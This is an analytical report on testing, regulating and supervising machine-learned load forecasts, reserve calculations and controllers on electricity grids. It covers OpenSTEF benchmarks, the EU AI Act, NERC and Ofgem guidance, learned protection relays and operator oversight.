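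Faulty data can be hard to notice because the model still produces a plausible forecast. OpenSTEF's *Reliability and Fallback* describes checks for missing data and for meters that stop updating. By default, the check for stopped meters flags only a load that stays at zero for 24 hours, so it would miss a meter frozen at 8 MW unless the user changes a setting.

When a check fails, the user's software has to choose a replacement forecast. The recommended replacement for a frozen meter is zero at every hour and every quantile. This makes sense for a disconnected customer, but for a busy transformer with a broken meter it would look like a confident forecast of no overload. Staff need a clear warning that the forecast is a fallback.

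### Propagating measurement uncertainty

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a standard way to calculate how uncertain inputs affect a result. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty u of the result is

u² = Σ (c<sub>i</sub> u<sub>i</sub>)²,

where u<sub>i</sub> is the uncertainty of input i and c<sub>i</sub> is the change in the result per unit of that input. With an uncertainty of 2°C and a sensitivity of 0.2 MW per degree, temperature contributes 0.4 MW. If sunshine contributes 0.3 MW, the total is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 MW. But an unexpected bank of cloud can make the day both colder and darker. If the two errors always occur together in this way, the total is 0.7 MW.

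The formula works only if the model is roughly linear over the range of likely errors. It fails for decision trees because a tiny change in an input usually leaves their prediction unchanged, so the sensitivities and the calculated uncertainty would be zero. The alternative is a Monte Carlo calculation, which draws thousands of plausible sets of inputs, runs the model on each and measures the spread of the results. The draws must preserve the links between variables and between successive hours.

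*Incorporating Weather Uncertainty in Energy Forecasts* (Reeze, van Es and Schilders, 2026) describes a related method tried at Alliander. The researchers replaced the single weather forecast with quantiles from a set of weather simulations and ran these through trained OpenSTEF models. They report better accuracy, calibration and detection of peaks on real equipment, but give no figures in their summary. Handling the dependence between weather variables remained difficult.

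Input uncertainty is only part of a forecast's uncertainty. Snow on solar panels or a major football match can change the load without appearing in any input, so Kok and colleagues want experts to list such influences in advance. A model trained on past weather forecasts has already learned from their errors, so adding the full weather uncertainty could count it twice and make the model's range too wide, which measuring coverage would reveal.

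### Two models with the same point error

Kok and colleagues illustrate the framework with 55 load series from Alliander, covering solar parks, wind parks, transformers, substations and medium-voltage feeders. They compare XGBoost, which uses boosted decision trees, with GBLinear, a linear model. The models had about the same average error, but GBLinear gave better probabilistic forecasts.

The score for the probabilistic forecasts was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(x) is the forecast probability that the load will be at most x, and y is the actual load,

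CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx,

where 1[x ≥ y] is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the absolute error. Suppose one forecast says 9 MW with certainty, and another gives equal chances to 8, 9 and 10 MW. If the load is 10 MW, both have a median error of 1 MW, but the CRPS is 1 for the first and 0.56 for the second. If the load is 9 MW, the certain forecast wins, with 0 against 0.22. The score therefore rewards forecasts that are as precise as the evidence allows but no more.

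OpenSTEF's *Benchmark Results* gives figures for day-ahead forecasts of the same 55 series in 2024. The table shows average scores as a percentage of each location's normal range of load.

| Model | Error of the median forecast | CRPS | CRPS weighted towards high loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 8.4% | 6.5% | 8.2% |
| GBLinear | 8.4% | 5.1% | 6.3% |
| Combination of GBLinear and another tree model | 7.8% | 4.9% | 5.9% |

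The first two models would rate as equal on point error alone, but an operator who acts when the 95% quantile exceeds a limit would have good reason to prefer GBLinear, whose CRPS is about a fifth lower. At solar parks, XGBoost had a slightly smaller point error than GBLinear but a higher weighted CRPS, at 11.3% against 7.7%.

These scores do not show how many overloads each model would catch. The weighted CRPS is still an average over the whole year. If Alliander had cut any of the recorded peaks, models that predicted the original peaks would also score worse unless the score was corrected. Kok and colleagues describe their results as provisional and intended only to illustrate the framework. GridData plans to publish full test reports by the end of the project in May 2028.

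### Are simpler models less prone to gross errors?

Kok and colleagues argue that models that are easier to interpret, such as random forests, are less likely to make the "stunning mistakes" seen in deep neural networks. Their examples come from image processing and language models, and they do not compare the two kinds of model on grid data.

Other studies give mixed evidence. Meisenbacher and colleagues found that models based on a turbine's power curve had lower errors than three deep learning models and needed less data cleaning. But *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels* (Chattopadhyay, Oelhaf and colleagues, 2026) found that Chronos-2, a large pre-trained model, did best at times of high demand. On 485 British low-voltage feeders, its average error at those times was 16%, compared with 20% for boosted trees and 23% for an average of the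 past seven days. Its error on the worst feeder was 46%, while the boosted trees and simple averages all exceeded 51%.

That comparison favoured Chronos-2. It received the latest data for every forecast, while the boosted trees were trained on a fixed 90-day period in an earlier season. The researchers also used its 70% quantile on these feeders, which raises the forecast and so helps when demand is high. Over all hours, the seven-day average had a smaller percentage error than Chronos-2 (21% against 23%). Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that complex models make worse errors.

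How a model behaves outside its training data seems more important than its simplicity. A random forest is built from decision trees, so it cannot predict a load higher than any in its training data, however easy it is to interpret. OpenSTEF's *Models* recommends GBLinear for congestion for this reason. A linear model can make the opposite error and extend a trend past a real limit, such as the maximum output of a solar park. The framework's worst-case tests would be better evidence about a particular model than the type of model it is.

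### Cost of the framework

Kok and colleagues accept that covering all ten elements can take considerable effort. The effort varies greatly from task to task. The historical comparison of XGBoost and GBLinear takes 30 to 60 minutes on a laptop, according to OpenSTEF's *XGBoost & GBLinear Benchmark*, and checks on input ranges and frozen meters run automatically. People who know the location must work out what the load would have been without past actions and list influences that no meter records.

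Data problems could add to the expense. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (Cremer, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of about 110 experts from grid operators, vendors and universities, 65% of whom named poor data or missing links between data sources as a barrier.

Alliander could not manually study thousands of locations in full after every retraining. It could study the procedure in depth on a sample of each type of location, run the automatic checks everywhere, and reserve further manual work for places where a missed overload would do the most damage. The draft leaves such choices open and sets no pass thresholds, so two operators could both follow it and accept very different risks. An independent validator, which EU law may require, would need agreed thresholds as well as a list of topics.

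Correcting the data for past actions should come first, despite the effort it takes. Without it, the historical tests, the choice between old and new models, and error monitoring can all favour a model that no longer predicts overloads.

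## What regulators and control rooms require

The GridData draft sets no thresholds that a forecast must pass, and neither do most of the rules that apply to AI on the grid. The European Union's AI Act sets detailed requirements for some systems, but under the European Commission's current interpretation it doesn't cover most forecasts. Regulators in North America and Britain have issued guidance, and New York has demanded an inventory. Much therefore depends on human operators, who can catch a bad forecast only if they have time to check it and information that the model lacked.

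### The EU's high-risk category

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on uses it classes as high-risk, including AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same date.

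The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May and consulted on them until 23 June. It does not appear to have adopted a final version. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the draft, lists three conditions that a grid system must meet to be high-risk. It must be a safety component, serve the management and operation of the electricity supply, and be used by a company that its government has designated as a critical entity. The same software can therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another.

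The first condition excludes the most systems. A safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting a dangerous situation or limiting damage. A system that only informs staff or reduces costs does not qualify.

### A forecast, a reserve calculation and a controller

A load forecast shown to an operator is outside the category. The European Commission gives two examples: a demand forecast used to optimise the grid and an assistant that predicts consumption. It excludes the first because other systems handle the core safety functions. Winter Storm Elliott shows the limits of this reasoning, because PJM's load forecast and the demand response that should have made up for it fell short at the same time.

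None of the Commission's examples matches software that sets reserves automatically. The closest is a system that forecasts grid imbalances, for instance every 15 minutes, under human supervision. The Commission accepts that a fault in this system could affect grid stability and the electricity supply, but places it outside the category because it has no direct link to harm. That argument is weaker for software whose results take effect without human review. But reserves protect the balance of supply and demand, and protect equipment only indirectly, so a calculation like Elia's would probably also fall outside the category. The 99% reserve rule applies to the calculation in any case.

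A controller is the most likely of the three to be high-risk, though this may depend on its purpose. The Commission treats AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not AI that only analyses traffic. By analogy, a controller that reroutes power to relieve overloaded lines would be high-risk. One that adjusts generators only to save money might count as optimisation, even though its mistakes could also overload a line.

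The boundary between high-risk and other AI is hardest to follow for monitoring tools. AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdown procedures, is high-risk, but AI that warns the control centre of an impending outage so that staff can switch loads in time is not. The Commission argues that such a warning is one precaution among several and that a false alarm does not cause an outage, but it overlooks missed warnings. Dutch congestion forecasts are warnings of this kind, and the danger is that a retrained model stops predicting overloads and nobody acts.

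Systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. It is unclear how the exemption applies to a model that is retrained every week. If retraining by the same procedure does not count as a design change, a model trained in 2032 could be exempt because its software dates from 2027.

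### What the duties would require

The table summarises the main duties, with an example of how an operator might meet each one for a learned controller.

| Duty | What the AI Act requires | Example for a controller |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, and test against measures and thresholds chosen in advance | A limit on overloads per day of operation, fixed before the simulations start |
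| Accuracy | An appropriate level, declared in the instructions for use | Results by season and weather as well as the yearly average |
| Robustness | Resilience to errors and faults; for systems that keep learning, measures against feedback loops | A tested fallback, and training data corrected for past actions |
| Human oversight | People who understand the system's limits, guard against over-reliance, and can override or stop it | Enough time and a separate source of information |
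| Records | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Inputs, model version, proposed action and any override |

The Act gives no figure for an appropriate level of accuracy, so two companies could set very different thresholds and both claim to comply. For critical infrastructure, the provider also assesses its own compliance, without an outside body. An operator that builds a controller for its own use would be the provider, so it would set the thresholds, run the tests and judge the results. Regulators can still inspect the documents afterwards.

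The requirement to limit feedback loops is unusually relevant to grids, as the Dutch transformer example showed. But the Commission's draft would probably exempt congestion forecasts from it, because they only advise staff.

### Guidance in North America and Britain

In November 2024, NERC, the body that writes North America's reliability standards, published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. Its survey drew 47 responses and found that load forecasting was the most advanced use. The sample is small, and organisations that already used AI may have been more likely to answer. NERC says AI should support operators, who should still make the final decisions.

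The white paper is guidance, so an operator can ignore it without breaking a rule. NERC's mandatory standards mostly concern results. For example, an operator that exceeds its imbalance limit for too long is in breach whether a neural network or a person caused the problem. This leaves operators free to choose their tools, but a violation is discovered only after the grid has been at risk.

NERC does not appear to have issued newer guidance on AI as a control-room tool. Its recent work on AI mostly concerns the electricity that data centres use. In July 2026 the federal regulator, FERC, told NERC to prepare mandatory standards for these and other computational loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

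On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission will compare those policies with commonly accepted governance frameworks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities will have to report twice a year.

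The order defines AI broadly enough to include any machine-based system that makes predictions to meet human goals. A load forecast therefore belongs in a New York inventory, although it would not count as high-risk in Europe. The inventory shows where utilities use AI, but not whether a forecast is reliable in a cold spell. The order applies to utilities, whereas the state's system operator answers mainly to FERC.

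Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, published guidance called *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* in May 2025. It recommends good practice in governance, risk assessment and staff skills, in proportion to the risk of each use. Like NERC's paper, it creates no approval process for new models. Companies must still comply with their licences and existing law.

### Functional safety and the testing of relays

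Engineers had ways of assuring safety equipment long before these rules. Functional safety standards such as IEC 61508 first set a limit on how often a safety function may fail dangerously. At the lowest of the standard's four levels, a function in continuous use must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Engineers estimate random hardware faults from the failure rates of components, and control design faults through detailed specifications, reviews and tests.

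A learned model's errors fit neither category well. Its weights do not wear out, so it has no component failure rate. There is also usually no specification of the correct output for every input, which is why machine learning is used. A reviewer can find no fault in the training code even though the model is wrong in severe cold.

Testing alone would not be enough. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets even the lowest level, a tester would need about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure. A model retrained every week would go through almost 1,800 versions in that time. Running many simulations in parallel would shorten the test, but the result would then depend on how well the simulations represent the real grid.

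Protective relays, which disconnect a faulty line within milliseconds, show what a good test looks like. One common type divides voltage by current to estimate the distance to a fault. If the whole line has an impedance of 10 ohms and the engineer sets the relay to trip at once below 8 ohms, a tester can simulate faults at 7.6 and 8.4 ohms and check that the relay trips at once only for the first. Once a sample of the design has passed such tests (a process called type-testing), a buyer can expect other units with the same hardware and software to behave the same way.

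A learned relay's decision may depend on thousands of weights and on the shape of the whole signal, so engineers cannot test it around a single setting such as 8 ohms. Retraining can also move the boundary between tripping and waiting. Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* that such systems enter the field with no established basis for testing or certification. They also explain that engineers are interested in learned relays because relays with fixed thresholds are under increasing strain. Wind and solar plants connect through power electronics, whose fault currents differ from those of conventional generators.

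### Two proposals for testing learned systems

Oelhaf and colleagues propose that every study of learned protection specify seven things:

- the task;
- the grid it covers;
- the measurements available;
- the time allowed for a decision;
- what counts as a correct answer and a valid test case;
- how the training and test data were separated;
- the results to report.

Much of the published evidence does not meet this standard. Of the 119 studies in an earlier review by the same group, only 16% used real-world data, 1.7% released code or models, and 52% did not state how often they sampled the signal.

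A small neural network trained on 9,022 simulated cases from a single 90 kV double line scored 0.991 out of 1 for identifying the type of fault from 20 milliseconds of data. But the test used the simulator's record to line up each sample with the start of the fault. A real relay would have to detect the start itself, and the score does not measure that step.

The same network was much worse at locating faults, with an average error of 10.2% of the line's length, or about 5 km on a 50 km line. Giving it fewer measurements roughly doubled that error but hardly affected its ability to identify the type of fault. A good score on one task is therefore weak evidence about another, even with the same line and data. A conventional method using synchronised measurements from both ends of the line located faults more accurately than the learned methods, though it had more information.

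The framework makes results easier to compare and audit, but it is not a certification procedure and sets no pass mark. After a model is retrained, a tester would still have to repeat the evaluation or show that the earlier results apply.

Vogt, Brosinsky and colleagues (2026), in a paper for the grid engineers' association CIGRE, propose a three-stage process for introducing AI in power systems: specifying the requirements, developing the system offline, and operating it online under supervision. A system moves to the next stage only if it meets set criteria. For a learned controller, one criterion could be a maximum number of overloads in simulations of past storms. The operator would have to set this limit before seeing the results, because it would be easy to relax afterward.

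Their case study uses AI to choose protection settings. This is more cautious than using a learned relay, because engineers can inspect the settings and test them with conventional tools before using them. In the 8-ohm example, the model might propose 7.5 ohms, but an ordinary, type-tested relay would still decide whether to trip during a fault. The settings could still be wrong for an unusual grid state, so someone has to check them against cases outside the model's training data as well.

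### Can an operator catch the errors?

Both NERC's position and the last CIGRE stage rely on human supervision. Whether this is realistic depends first on how much time the supervisor has. A person can study a day-ahead forecast for an hour, but cannot review a signal that changes every four seconds or a relay that acts in milliseconds. *Organising AI for safety* (Gazos, Kahn and colleagues, 2025), a desk study of small local grids, draws on a theory of accidents that treats power grids as a prime example of tight coupling, where one event quickly leads to the next and leaves little opportunity to intervene.

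Operator review may not be enough protection, even with five minutes for each decision. Suppose a controller proposes an action every five minutes and 1 in 1,000 proposals would cause a collapse. An operator who catches 90% of the dangerous proposals reduces the risk to 1 in 10,000 per decision, which still leaves a 55% chance of at least one collapse over four weeks. Spending two minutes on each proposal would also take up 40% of every shift.

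Staff may catch fewer than 90% of errors on the days that matter most, because an operator who sees the same weather forecast as the model will tend to be wrong on the same days. If staff catch 90% of errors overall but only 30% of those caused by a bad weather forecast, they offer little protection in a storm. An independent check needs different information, such as live measurements, a second weather provider or a record of similar days.

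Some of the best available evidence from a control room comes from PJM during Elliott, when staff adjustments reduced the forecast error for 23 December but increased the error for the 24th by almost the same amount. Two decisions are too few to judge PJM's staff, but they show that human judgement can make a poor forecast worse.

Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's advice without checking it, may weaken supervision further. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with a simulated flight task. Participants with a reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that the aid failed to report. Some also followed its advice when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were always correct. Participants without the aid monitored better. None of the participants were grid operators, whose training might reduce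 the effect, so testing operators in a grid simulator would provide much stronger evidence.

Skill loss takes longer to appear. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes over routine work and leaves people with the difficult cases, for which they now have less practice. A dispatcher who rarely prepares a forecast may be slow to produce one when the model fails in a storm. Regular drills without the model would help, though they take staff time and may not feel much like an emergency.

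*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) describes GridOptions as the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission control room. Many tools make one recommendation for the operator to accept or reject, but GridOptions presents evidence for and against several options. This should encourage operators to think for themselves, though comparing options takes time. The paper is conceptual and does not test whether operators make better decisions this way.

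Another design alerts the operator in advance when the AI has low confidence in its actions. This uses the operator's limited attention better than reviewing every action, but it works only if the AI's confidence is low when its actions are likely to be wrong. In the N-1 screening tests, the linear estimate was wrong with high confidence, and a similar fault in an AI assistant would trigger no alert.

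### The case for relying on operators

The best argument for human supervision is that people can handle events nobody anticipated. Gazos and colleagues point out that operators can improvise, whereas the narrow learned controllers they consider are limited by their training data. For example, an operator might phone a power station to ask whether its fuel line has frozen, information that may not be among a model's inputs.

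ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, discovered the double counting of holidays before Winter Storm Elliott arrived, but it found the errors in its 2026 reserve model only after the model had set requirements too low. The double counting may have been easier to notice because a forecaster can compare a Christmas forecast with previous Christmases. A reserve requirement that is slightly too low looks much like a correct one, and on most days nothing happens to reveal the mistake.

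Staff are probably a useful safeguard where they have time, relevant experience and independent information. An operator can measure this by saving every forecast before and after staff change it, then comparing the errors, especially on days of unusual weather. It could also plant errors in simulator exercises. If staff catch 14 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. An assurance case that assumes a 90% detection rate would therefore need better evidence.

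### Can utilities audit their AI systems?

These comparisons require records that many utilities may not have. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) thinks most utilities could not trace an AI system's actions back to the information and reasoning behind them, though this is one person's judgement and not a survey result. The New York inventories should eventually give better evidence, at least about utilities' written policies.

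A useful record of a forecast would include the input data as they arrived, the exact version of the model, its output, and any changes staff made, with their reasons. The original inputs matter because weather and meter data are often corrected later. An auditor who reruns the model with corrected data may get a good forecast and wrongly conclude that the software failed on the day.

Existing controls may not record every change to a model. NERC's mandatory cybersecurity standard CIP-010 requires operators to keep a baseline of the software and settings on important systems and to manage changes to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a vendor can change how a tool behaves by updating its model, without altering that baseline. Ampyx sells advice on such matters, but the concern is plausible. If a control-room tool sends its data to a model on a vendor's server,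 the vendor can change the model while the software installed at the utility stays the same. A contract could require the vendor to announce updates and keep the old version available for comparison.

Elia's reserve calculation shows that a learned system can be easy to audit when its settings are published and its results are repeatable. An operator with thousands of weekly models could do something similar by archiving the training data, code and seed. An auditor could then rebuild any model, and the operator would not have to store every version.

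Companies also have to keep records long enough to compare one winter with the next and to investigate major storms. The AI Act's six-month minimum would let a company delete its January logs in July, before it could compare them with the next winter's. PJM published its report on Winter Storm Elliott nearly seven months after the storm, and FERC and NERC took longer.
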